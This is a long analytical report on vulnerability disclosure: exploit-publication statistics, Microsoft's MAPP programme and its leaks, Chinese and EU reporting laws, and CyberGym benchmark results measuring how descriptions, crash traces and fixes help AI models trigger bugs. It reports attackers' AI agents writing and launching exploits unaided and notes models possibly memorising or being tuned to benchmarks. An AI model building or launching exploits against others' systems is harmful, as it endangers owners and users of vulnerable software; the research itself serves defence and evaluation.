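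The analysts then tested whether publishing exploit code early helped defenders. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a vulnerability when the exploit came out before the patch and 53 days when the patch came first, so early exploit code did not seem to make them act faster. Kenna Security treats this as evidence against the claim that early publication speeds up patches. But the data covers when users installed patches, and Arora and colleagues studied when vendors released them, so both results can be right. The count also began when the vulnerability became public, even if there was no patch yet for users to install, which may explain the ten-day difference.

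Kenna Security also compared exploited vulnerabilities with and without public exploit code. Those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity and affected six times as many organisations. Kenna concluded that publishing exploits before patches, and perhaps publishing them at all, helps attackers more than defenders. This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right.

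### Why the question is hard to settle

Exploit writers and attackers are interested in the same important bugs. Researchers are more likely to publish code for a flaw in a popular server than for one in an obscure program, and attackers would prefer to target the server even if nobody published anything. Householder and colleagues found that exploit code was slightly more likely for vulnerabilities with higher severity scores.

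An invented example shows how much this could matter. Out of 10,000 bugs, 1,000 are attractive to attackers, who exploit 30% of those and 1% of the rest. Researchers publish attack code for 50% of the attractive bugs and 2% of the rest. In this example, the code has no effect on attackers.

| | Public code | Exploited | No public code | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive bugs | 500 | 150 | 500 | 150 |
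| Other bugs | 180 | 2 | 8,820 | 88 |
| All bugs | 680 | 152 (22%) | 9,320 | 238 (2.6%) |

The bottom row alone would suggest that publishing code makes exploitation over eight times as likely. Kenna Security's real data looks almost the same. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of its vulnerabilities, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. So attackers exploited 20% of the vulnerabilities with code (1.3 ÷ 6.5) and about 2.6% of those without (2.4 ÷ 93.5). A gap of this size could therefore arise even if published code were harmless, though the match doesn't prove that it is.

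Attacks can also prompt people to write exploit code. Jang wrote code for flaws that were in the news because attackers were using them. The estimate of 100,000 infections appeared the day after Jang published the code, so the code can have caused few of them, if any. A table of vulnerabilities would still list the Exchange flaws as having both public exploit code and mass exploitation. Kenna Security says it ruled out every other explanation for the 98-day shift, but it tested only faster patching and faster detection, not whether attackers' interest had prompted the code.

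Counts of attacks also depend on who collects them and how. Kenna Security's 3.7% comes to about 2,200 exploited vulnerabilities, or roughly 550 for each year of publication, while Google's threat intelligence group recorded 127 in all of 2025. The figures differ because Kenna Security counted anything that its partners' sensors flagged as an attempt, over a longer period, and Google uses its own records of exploitation. Sensors also recognise an attack more easily once someone has written a rule for it. If public code helps people write those rules, attacks on vulnerabilities with public code will look more common than they are.

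A better study would compare similar vulnerabilities whose exploit code came out at different times for reasons unrelated to attackers, such as a change in a research team's publication rule. Researchers would also need sensors that could recognise the attacks before the code was public.

### Time to exploitation in 2025 and 2026

All of these studies describe attackers who worked without today's AI models. More recent figures mostly measure how soon attacks begin, and they differ greatly depending on which event they count from.

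Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects Mandiant's figures, which are negative when attacks typically begin before the patch. Flashpoint measures from disclosure instead (Vicarius, *AI is now rewriting the rules of vulnerability exploitation*). The security company Rapid7 also measures from disclosure, but only for serious vulnerabilities. Its figure for the third quarter of 2026 is based on 43 of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

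| Company | Clock starts at | Earlier average | Latest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | 63 days (2018–19) | −7 days (2025, estimate) |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | 745 days (2020) | 44 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Disclosure | not given | 3 days (third quarter of 2026) |

Two of the companies report figures for 2025 that differ by 51 days. Averages for recent vulnerabilities also leave out attacks that haven't happened yet, which makes the newest figures look shorter. Even so, Mandiant's and Flashpoint's figures have both fallen steeply, and the way they were measured probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

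Published code isn't necessarily the reason that the time to exploitation has shortened. Mandiant's average is below zero because attackers exploited many vulnerabilities before a patch existed, usually without any public code to copy. Rules about when to publish exploits can do little to prevent those attacks.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's September 2026 report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, is more useful here because it separates zero-days from n-days. It covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. According to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), attackers exploited an average of 18 vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, and the zero-days among them rose from eight to 11. By subtraction, n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to about seven, so attackers seem to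 be making more use of what is already public.

Google thinks it "possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI tools analyse patches, announcements and proof-of-concept code than to look for new zero-days. Google can't tell from its data how much each of these three sources contributes. In one case, one group exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. Exploitation is still rare overall, at 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

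By November, Google had found attackers who did not need anyone else's exploit code. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attackers' system of AI agents compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and launched it without human help. A published exploit saves such attackers only some time and computing. Rapid7 is more sceptical about the scale of the change. AI played an operational part in just 8% of the threat reports it tracked that quarter, and its intelligence chief, Christiaan Beek, says an explosion in AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized".

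Defenders have not sped up to match. Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Kenna Security had recommended a longer gap between a patch and the release of exploit code, and praised Project Zero for a then-new rule that gave users 30 extra days to patch. That delay protects only organisations that patch within 30 days, which is about a third of the median time Moody's found.

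### What defenders do with exploit code

Defenders use exploit code mainly to write detection rules, which are patterns that security software looks for in network traffic or files. An analyst runs the exploit against a test machine, records what it sends and what it leaves behind, and turns this into a rule. Defenders also build exploits into tools that test their own systems, which can reveal a forgotten server or one where the patch failed to install.

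Detecting break-ins matters even to organisations that patch at once. Attackers had been breaking into Exchange servers since January 2021, so a company that installed the March patch the day it came out could already have had an intruder. When attackers exploited two zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler products in September 2026, Mandiant's Charles Carmakal advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before patching, because the patch alone might not remove the attacker.

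It is less clear that defenders need the exploit to be public. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says most security vendors start writing rules when a vulnerability is published, which is also when most attackers start work. Public code could help vendors write rules faster, but Kenna Security found that detection rules appeared sooner when the patch came before the exploit. Kenna suspects researchers and vendors coordinated better in those cases. The vulnerabilities in the two groups may also have differed in other ways, so this comparison has the same weakness as those that count against publication.

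An exploit that a trusted researcher has tested saves defenders from checking fakes. This is more useful than it was in 2021, because Google reports that defenders now face a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". Many defenders could manage without the full exploit if they had a finished detection rule or a scanner that recognises an unpatched server without attacking it. Whoever makes these tools has to see the exploit or the technical details, but that could be a small number of security companies. Microsoft already had a programme for giving such companies details before its patches came out.

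## Microsoft's early-warning programme: triggering code for selected defenders

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in October 2008, gives security companies a head start on attackers by sending them details of vulnerabilities in Microsoft products shortly before the patches come out. Microsoft releases most of its patches together on one Tuesday a month. Burt (2012), in *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*, quotes a Microsoft manager, Maarten Van Horenbeeck, who said that security vendors were racing attackers to work out what each patch repaired.

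### Who gets the details, and how early

To join, a company must sell security products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, sign a non-disclosure agreement and show that it can keep the data safe. Microsoft excludes companies that make tools for attacking networks, including the penetration-testing tools that organisations use on their own systems. Applicants must also disclose any obligation to report vulnerabilities to third parties, a condition that doesn't appear in an older Microsoft FAQ.

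In 2012, according to Burt, members received a technical write-up of each vulnerability, steps for recognising a file or network message that would trigger it, and signs of an attack, such as log entries. They also received proof-of-concept files that triggered the vulnerability but did nothing malicious. Microsoft now says it shares proof-of-concept code only occasionally.

Members use this material to write antivirus definitions and filters for intrusion prevention systems, which inspect network traffic and block what looks like an attack. A good filter can protect a computer whose owner hasn't installed the patch. Members must write these protections themselves, and 30 days after each release they report which vulnerabilities they covered.

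How early a member gets the information depends on its tier:

| Tier | Time before the patches | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies in countries with mandatory disclosure laws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Other new members |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data with Microsoft |
| Validate | not given | Invited members that test Microsoft's guidance |

The clearest figure for the benefit comes from Microsoft (2009), which reports that Sourcefire, a maker of intrusion detection software, needed about eight hours to analyse a patch, write its own proof of concept and build a detection rule, but only about two with MAPP. The earlier start matters more than the time saved. Without the programme, Sourcefire's customers would be unprotected for the first eight hours after a patch came out, whereas 24 hours' notice lets Sourcefire finish the rule long before the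 patch is released. This is one company's estimate, published by the programme's owner, but eight hours matters more now than it did in 2009. In *Vulnerability shielding*, a November 2026 post about protecting unpatched systems, Microsoft says that attackers can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit within hours and that 38% of critical exposures from its monthly patches stay open for more than five days.

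### The leak of 2012

In 2011 the researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in Windows' remote desktop protocol, which lets people operate a computer remotely. Auriemma sold it to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme then run by HP that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors. Microsoft released a patch on 13 March 2012. Two days later it learned that code triggering the flaw was public, as Microsoft's Yunsun Wee announced in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012). The code could crash a computer but not take it over. The code's details appeared to match what Microsoft had given MAPP members.

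The code had appeared on a Chinese website. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it contained a packet, a small unit of network data, that Auriemma had written and sent to ZDI. That narrowed the source of the leak to the people who had handled his report. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reported that ZDI was "100% confident" the leak had not come from its side.

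In May, Microsoft removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network-security company, from the programme. Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*, said an investigation into the disclosure had found that the company breached its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft did not explain how it had traced the leak or exactly what the company had done, so it is unclear whether someone there published the code deliberately or passed it to a person who did.

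The leak probably did limited damage. By Wee's dates, the code became public two days after Microsoft released the patch, although Burt wrote that the leak gave attackers the code before Microsoft could release one. The code may have circulated privately earlier, since members had received the details in advance. Attackers still had to turn the crash into an exploit. Network Computing reported a $1,500 reward for the first person to do so for Metasploit, a penetration-testing tool.

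### Two suspected leaks

Microsoft suspected another leak after the Exchange attacks of 2021. Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak*, which relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that Microsoft feared members had tipped off hackers around 18 February, 12 days before the patches. The inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies. Microsoft declined to comment on any leak, and the Chinese foreign ministry said China opposes all online attacks. Hafnium had been using the flaws since January, so a leak in February could explain only how other groups got them.

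In July 2025, attackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The sequence of events made a leak plausible:

- **May:** the researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated the flaw at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.
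- **24 June to 7 July:** MAPP members received technical details, according to TMCnet's *Microsoft Probes Potential MAPP Leak Following SharePoint Breaches*, which cites other reports.
- **7 July:** the first known attacks took place. Microsoft attributed them to Chinese hackers, as ProPublica reported.
- **8 July:** Microsoft released a patch. The hackers got around it, and Microsoft had to issue a stronger one.

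Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, again citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating whether the programme had leaked. An attack the day before the patch is suspicious because the attackers can't have learned about the flaw by studying the patch, but they could have found it independently or learned of it through someone involved in the contest. The later attacks could have happened without a leak, since the first patch was public by then and attackers could study why it fell short.

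Microsoft changed the programme that same month. About a dozen Chinese companies were members, and they would now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) quotes a spokesman, David Cuddy, who said the limits apply to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". That reason would apply even if nobody had leaked anything, so the restriction doesn't show that the investigation found a culprit.

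The title of *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the American think tank FDD, overstates the change, because Microsoft still lists Alibaba, Baidu and several other Chinese companies as partners. Windows Central reported that these companies would get the description at the same time as the patches, but according to Microsoft's FAQ they get it six hours before the patches.

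### China's 48-hour rule

The law behind the restriction took effect on 1 September 2021. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued it, according to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021). Suppliers of network products must report vulnerabilities in those products to the industry ministry within two days (The Record, *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*). Researchers may not publish details before a patch is available unless they coordinate with both the product's owner and the ministry, according to B2B Cyber Security. The rules also restrict the publication of exploit code.

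Critics fear that the state uses these reports to attack. In a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, researchers warned that China controls several hacking groups and could pass them the information at once. They suspected that the ministry's database was already supplying zero-days, B2B Cyber Security reported. They inferred this from the rules and from how many zero-days Chinese groups use, and it is hard to test from outside. But the state does have time to exploit a flaw before it is fixed, because the ministry has the report after two days and a vendor often needs weeks to produce a patch.

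It is less clear whether the law covers what MAPP members learn from Microsoft. Lawfare, summarising a podcast with two of the study's authors, says researchers must report every flaw they discover. Mok and The Record describe a narrower duty, under which suppliers must report flaws in their own products. Under the narrower reading, a Chinese antivirus company would not have to report a flaw in Windows. Microsoft avoids the question by applying its limit to every member in a country with such a law. A government could also pressure a company informally, whatever the law requires.

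Because the deadline is 48 hours, the length of the warning determines whether a report is due before or after the patch. If a company did have to report a Microsoft flaw and learned of it five days before the patch, its report would be due three days before users could protect themselves. With six hours' notice, the report would be due 42 hours after the patch. The company could still report early, but the government would then have at most six hours to use the flaw against fully updated systems.

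### The European reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in any product with digital elements that they sell in the EU. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of such a vulnerability, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the system owner's permission. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents that affect their products.

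Manufacturers report through the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a patch or other remedy becoming available. According to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026), the notification goes to ENISA and to one national incident response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. That team forwards it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available.

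| | China, since September 2021 | EU, since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Suppliers of network products | Manufacturers of products with digital elements |
| Which vulnerabilities | All those they learn of in their products | Only those that attackers are exploiting |
| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Industry ministry | National response teams and ENISA |

While the EU was drafting the law, critics objected that it would collect details of unfixed flaws in one place, where spies or criminals could steal them and governments might be tempted to use them. Defenders of the law can reply that at least one attacker already knows about every flaw reported, so the database reveals less than China's. The 72-hour notification contains only general information and an initial assessment, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*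 (2026). In exceptional circumstances, authorities can delay passing it on, and ENISA then sees only part of the report at first. Before the platform launched, AISLE (2026), a security company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, checked its code for ENISA.

The reply is good but incomplete, because a leak from the platform could still turn a small attack into a large one. Bilge and Dumitras found that most of the zero-day attacks they studied reached very few computers before disclosure. A flaw that one group is using quietly against a few targets would be valuable to every other group. AI models are also changing how much an attacker could do with only a general description of a flaw.

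Little is known about the platform's first months because most published accounts cover only the launch. It opened on the day the duty began, in English only, and manufacturers had to type each notification into a web form because they could not submit reports automatically. The platform will accept voluntary reports of other vulnerabilities and near misses in a later phase. From December 2027, the duty will also apply to organisations that look after open-source software. There are no public figures yet on whether the reports have helped anyone or leaked.

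Microsoft has the same duty for its own products. Its FAQ doesn't define "mandatory disclosure", so the limit on MAPP members could in principle extend to European companies. Microsoft would have little reason to apply it to them, since the European duty covers only flaws in a manufacturer's own products that attackers are already using.

### Can defenders manage with a description?

The 2025 restriction is based on the assumption that a written description is still useful to a security company and much less useful to an attacker. That depends on how detailed the description is. For Picta, the invented picture library, a general description might be that certain damaged pictures cause a memory error. A security company can do little with that except tell its customers to update. A detailed description would name the picture format and explain that Picta doesn't check the width. The company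 could then block every picture of that format with an impossible width, but an attacker could use the same two facts to make a crash file. A description detailed enough to replace the triggering input for defenders is therefore nearly as sensitive as the input.

Having the input doesn't guarantee a good filter either. In *The MAPP zero-day protection scam* (Errata Security, 2012), Robert Graham accused vendors of writing filters that recognised Microsoft's sample but missed other attacks on the same flaw. In Picta's case, such a filter would block one particular crash file but let through a picture with a different wrong width. Graham had worked with MAPP samples and said that his own team's filters, which targeted the flaw itself, caught about two out of three attacks that used a different pattern. He named TippingPoint as an offender but had not tested its filter. One reader pointed out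 that TippingPoint had reported the flaw to Microsoft through ZDI and so hardly needed a sample from MAPP.

Other readers defended the samples. One argued that it is hard to write any filter without a sample. Another said that proof-of-concept code helps the makers of vulnerability scanners, who need to check remotely whether a computer is still at risk, and complained that MAPP no longer admitted them. A sample is also the simplest way to test a finished filter.

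Microsoft's practice suggests that a detailed description is often enough, since even the programme's most trusted members get code only occasionally. Entry-tier members are worse off because their information is general as well as late. Sourcefire's eight hours of work began with taking the patch apart, which nobody outside Microsoft can do until the patch is out. If the description is too vague to work from, the six hours' notice is almost useless, and their customers wait as long for protection as they would without the programme. Most of those customers are presumably in China.

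Microsoft could measure how much the triggering code helps members cover vulnerabilities. Members already report which vulnerabilities they covered, and about a dozen lost access to the code in July 2025. Microsoft could compare those members' coverage before and after that date, using the other members as a control group.

### More members, more risk

MAPP had 47 members in July 2009, 65 a year later according to Microsoft (2010), and 81 in 2021. If each member has the same chance *p* of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others, then for *n* members

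chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The programme's history gives a rough value for *p*. Over 18 years, with an average of about 70 members, it had one confirmed leak in about 1,260 member-years, so *p* is about 0.08%. If the leaks suspected in 2021 and 2025 both happened, the total is three and *p* is about 0.24%.

| Members | Yearly chance of a leak, if there was one in 18 years | If there were three |
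|---|---|---|
| 47 | 4% | 11% |
| 81 | 6% | 18% |
| 200 (hypothetical) | 15% | 38% |

The true figures may be higher, because a member that quietly passes details to a few attackers may never be caught. The 2012 leak was discovered only because someone posted the code on a public website. The risk of a leak also depends on how many people have access, not only on how many companies do. The journalist Ryan Naraine warned in 2008 that a rogue employee at a member company could steal the data.

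In 2009 the largest members each protected hundreds of millions of customers, and the smallest only tens of thousands. Adding a small company therefore protects far fewer customers than adding a large one, but it can leak just as much. This is a good argument for tiers, which give the longest warning to a few members with a good record.

It also shows that Microsoft must have believed in 2025 that the 12 members from whom it withheld the code carried far more than their share of the risk. If all 81 members were equally likely to leak, withholding the code from those 12 would lower the yearly chance of a leak only from 18% to 15%, even on the more pessimistic assumption. Microsoft had some grounds for this belief. The one member it had publicly blamed for a leak was Chinese, and Chinese law may require such companies to share what they know.

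Microsoft also considered watermarking after the Exchange attacks, according to Windows Central. If each member received a slightly different copy of the code, Microsoft could trace a leaked copy to its source. In 2012, Auriemma's packet had accidentally narrowed the source of the code to people who had handled the report. A watermark can't prevent a leak, but members have more reason to be careful if they know Microsoft can trace their copy. It also fails if the attacker rewrites the code or never publishes it.

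## CyberGym: how much a description, a crash report or a fix helps a model

Microsoft's 2025 restriction was based on the assumption that attackers can do much less with a description than with triggering code. Researchers can test this for AI models, at least on open-source software, with CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. They can give a model more or less information about the same bug and measure how often it builds a triggering input.

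### The task

In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,507 fixed vulnerabilities from 188 projects. They adapted 1,368 from ARVO and added 139 newer ones from OSS-Fuzz, the latest disclosed in April 2025. They included only bugs whose patches were at least three months old, and reran every original input to confirm that it crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one.

The model works as an agent that can run commands, search the source code and try inputs on the old version. The input it produces must then pass the same test as the original ones. The median program has about 387,000 lines of code, while the median original triggering input is only 259 bytes.

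The model never receives the original input, because that is the answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues write that CyberGym "includes" one for each bug, and they have published the dataset, but it is unclear from this whether the public download contains the inputs. Including them would hardly help attackers, who can already get them through ARVO and OSS-Fuzz. It matters more for the test, because an agent with internet access could look up the answer. In Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a May 2026 rerun without internet access, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 11.6% of the bugs, compared with 9.4% in the original study, so its original score probably didn't depend on looking up answers.

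### Four levels of information

CyberGym has four levels, each adding something to the one before. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on all four. The third column shows what the model would receive for Picta's bug.

| Level | The model receives | In Picta's case | Success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The old source code | Picta 2.3 | 3.5% | |
| 1 | Also a description | A sentence about the unchecked width | 9.4% | 5.9 points |
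| 2 | Also the crash trace | The functions that were running at the crash, with line numbers | 13.1% | 3.7 points |
| 3 | Also the fix | The added check and the code of Picta 2.4 | 17.1% | 4.0 points |

The description helped most, although the median description was only 24 words long. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions by rephrasing the messages that developers had attached to their fixes. All the extra information together raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points, or about 205 bugs.

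Anyone who has the original input can trigger the bug every time. For someone relying on GPT-4.1, having the input therefore raised the success rate by 90.6 percentage points over having only the description, and by 82.9 points over having everything except the input. In 2025, a project that published its fix and a full account of the bug but withheld the input still kept most attackers who relied on GPT-4.1 from reproducing the crash.

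Hints helped so little because GPT-4.1 often could not build a file that triggered the bug. It reproduced 43.5% of the bugs whose original input was shorter than ten bytes, but only about 3% to 6% of those with inputs over 100 bytes, which make up two thirds of the benchmark. The model can learn from a description of Picta's bug that the width must be wrong, but it still has to produce a picture file that is otherwise valid enough for Picta to reach the bug.

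The levels are a limited measure of uplift. The gains depend on the order in which information is added, and a crash trace might help a model more if it had no description. No level provides the fix without the crash trace, although an attacker who watches a project's public source code usually has the fix but not the trace. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* treats the description level as the most realistic and says that the crash trace and the fix "leak parts of the solution".

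The 5.9 points probably overstate how much a description helps an attacker who would accept any bug. Without a description, the model may find a different bug that is also in the repaired version, and the test counts this as a failure. In the first version of the paper, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 found slightly more bugs in repaired versions when it had no description.

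### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

An earlier experiment found a far larger effect. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 15 known flaws to exploit. It succeeded on 13 of them (87%) with the public description and on one (7%) without it. A flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts worked. A single attempt with the description succeeded 40% of the time.

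Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, disagreed with the study's conclusions and pointed out that the data set was small and consisted mostly of web flaws. The agent could also search the web, where other people may already have published an exploit, so the description may have helped partly by telling GPT-4 what to search for. Fang and colleagues did show that GPT-4 had not simply memorised the flaws, since it exploited nine of the 11 that became public after its training data ended. They left the agent's instructions out of the public paper and offered them on request.

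The two studies' results differ so much partly because the tasks were hard in different ways. Many web flaws are easy to exploit once located, so the description supplied most of what GPT-4 lacked. Even so, without a description GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases and exploited only one. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 often had the bug's location and still failed.

### Scores in late 2026

The best results in the 2026 version of the CyberGym paper were 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the full benchmark and 22.0% for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 bugs, both with the description. Anthropic's Mythos model scored 83.1% in April 2026, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. Several companies now claim over 90%, including the security company NSFOCUS, which reports 93.6% for a system built on the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

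The most closely examined result comes from Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. They gave GLM-5.3, a newer model in the same series, one attempt of up to four hours at each bug, with the description but no web tools. It succeeded on 85.3% of the bugs.

Ding and Wu then checked whether its inputs triggered the right bugs. They found that the test on two versions doesn't always exclude crashes caused by other bugs, although *CyberFactory* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, states that it "rules out inputs that crash for incidental reasons". Of the 1,286 successful inputs, 89 triggered a different bug that developers had also fixed between the two versions, and there was too little evidence to tell for another ten. Without these 99, the score is 78.8%. This figure is approximate because a language model made many of the judgments and nobody has independently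 validated them.

The check can also reject a correct input. Ding and Wu judged that the "repaired" version still contained part or all of the bug in 217 of the 1,507 tasks, so an input that triggers the right bug may crash both versions. They also found 110 tasks in which the description and the fix referred to a different bug from the one in the crash report. GLM-5.3 passed 70 of these (64%), compared with 90% of the tasks in which they found no problem. In 28 of the 70 passes, it triggered a different bug from the intended one. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, but the model seems to follow descriptions and to be misled by wrong ones.

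Publishing a description while withholding the input protects open-source software much less than it did in 2025. For someone who already has the description, the input adds 90.6 points with GPT-4.1 but only 14.7 with GLM-5.3, or 21.2 if the model has to hit the right bug. The loss of protection applies only to crashes, since an exploit takes further work, and only to attackers with a strong model that doesn't refuse. It also doesn't apply directly to Microsoft's products, because attackers don't have their source code.

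The levels that provide more than a description can no longer separate the best models by much. A crash trace and a fix together could add at most 14.7 points to GLM-5.3's score and 6.4 to NSFOCUS's. depthfirst argues that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning for the benchmark more than real ability, which is plausible given the faults that Ding and Wu found. But depthfirst is a security company with its own internal evaluation, so it has some interest in the industry moving on from CyberGym. Fixes still matter outside the benchmark, since Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits across 18 recent Firefox patches.

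Testing models without the description would be more informative, but companies mostly publish scores for the level that includes it. The nearest substitute is Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), updated in November. In 60 of its tasks, the model must trigger a bug without any description, and these bugs were all collected after CyberGym's. In another 56, the model receives the triggering input and must repair the bug. The main leaderboard combines the two halves, but its scores still imply a minimum for the first. GLM-5.3 scored 72% overall, so even if it repaired every bug in the second half, it must have triggered at least 44% of those in the first. For the top model, Wonder, the minimum is about 61%.

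GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% without a description. The bugs are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that strong models now find many bugs without a hint. If GLM-5.3 did as well on CyberGym's bugs, a description would raise its score by at most about 41 points, and possibly far less. The benefit of a hint may well rise and then fall as models improve, since a weak model can't use the hint and a very strong one doesn't need it.

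Low scores on CyberBench don't always mean low ability, because Vals AI counts refusals as failures. GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, below many weaker models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which probably explains much of its low score.

### Did the models already know the bugs?

All of CyberGym's bugs were public before the benchmark existed, so a model's training data could have included information about them. To test for this, Wang, Shi and colleagues compared each model's scores on bugs disclosed before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older bugs and 12.1% on the newer ones. GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% on the older bugs and 5.6% on the newer ones.

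The 2026 version gives the underlying counts and adds two models.

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Three of the models did about as well on bugs they could not have read about as on older ones, so memory probably wasn't the main reason for their success. Without a description, GPT-4.1 reproduced five of its 142 newer bugs, or 3.5%, the same rate as on the whole benchmark.

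But the samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 points higher on the older bugs to about 8 points higher on the newer ones. Memory could therefore account for up to half of its score on the older bugs without the test detecting it.

The newer bugs may also be easier, which would hide any advantage a model gets from remembering the older ones. GLM-5.3 solved 92.1% of the 139 newer bugs, which Wang, Shi and colleagues added, and 84.6% of the older ones from ARVO. Both groups were probably public before its training ended, so memory is unlikely to explain the gap. If the newer bugs were easier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet too, equal scores on the two groups would suggest that memory helped it somewhat on the older ones.

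The comparison can detect whether a model has memorized particular bugs, but not whether training on them has made it better at triggering bugs in general. A model trained on thousands of public reports may also get better at triggering bugs disclosed after its training. Its scores would then rise equally on both sides of the cutoff, so the comparison would miss the improvement. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much public reports add to a model's skill, which matters more for anyone deciding whether to publish a corpus. It is even weaker evidence about models that developers deliberately train to make triggering inputs, as Xiaomi did with MiMo. *Mastermind* (2026) describes a system that uses CyberGym's scoring stages as rewards in training as well as in evaluation.

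Stronger models have revived the concern that models learn the bugs in a benchmark from public sources. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits, and then on a new version with vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. We would expect drops this large if the models had already learned the old bugs, but they could also occur if the recent vulnerabilities are harder to exploit.

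### Live vulnerabilities found along the way

Some of the inputs that models produced for CyberGym crashed the repaired version of a program as well as the old one. In the first version of the study, Wang, Shi and colleagues ran 540 such inputs on the newest version of each program, and 32 still caused crashes, which came from nine distinct bugs. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 search the newest versions of 431 projects without any description, and it found eight more bugs. Of the 17 bugs, 15 were unreported zero-days and two had already been disclosed.

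The 2026 version reports 34 zero-days. Nine were by-products of the benchmark and had been in the programs for at least 969 days on average, even though all of these projects were in OSS-Fuzz. The other 25 came from the search of the 431 projects, which the researchers repeated with GPT-5. GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found seven, including four that both models found.

GPT-5 therefore rediscovered more than half of what GPT-4.1 found. The samples are tiny and both models used the same agent software on the same projects, but the overlap is far above the rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year in Ablon and Bogart's data. If other people run similar models on the same code, an embargo on such bugs may not protect users for long.

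Wang, Shi and colleagues reported all the zero-days to the maintainers and promised to withhold the inputs until a patch was available or 90 days had passed. Maintainers had patched ten of the 34 when the researchers wrote the 2026 version. By then the 90 days had run out for the 15 bugs in the first version, so the promise allowed them to publish those inputs even without a patch.

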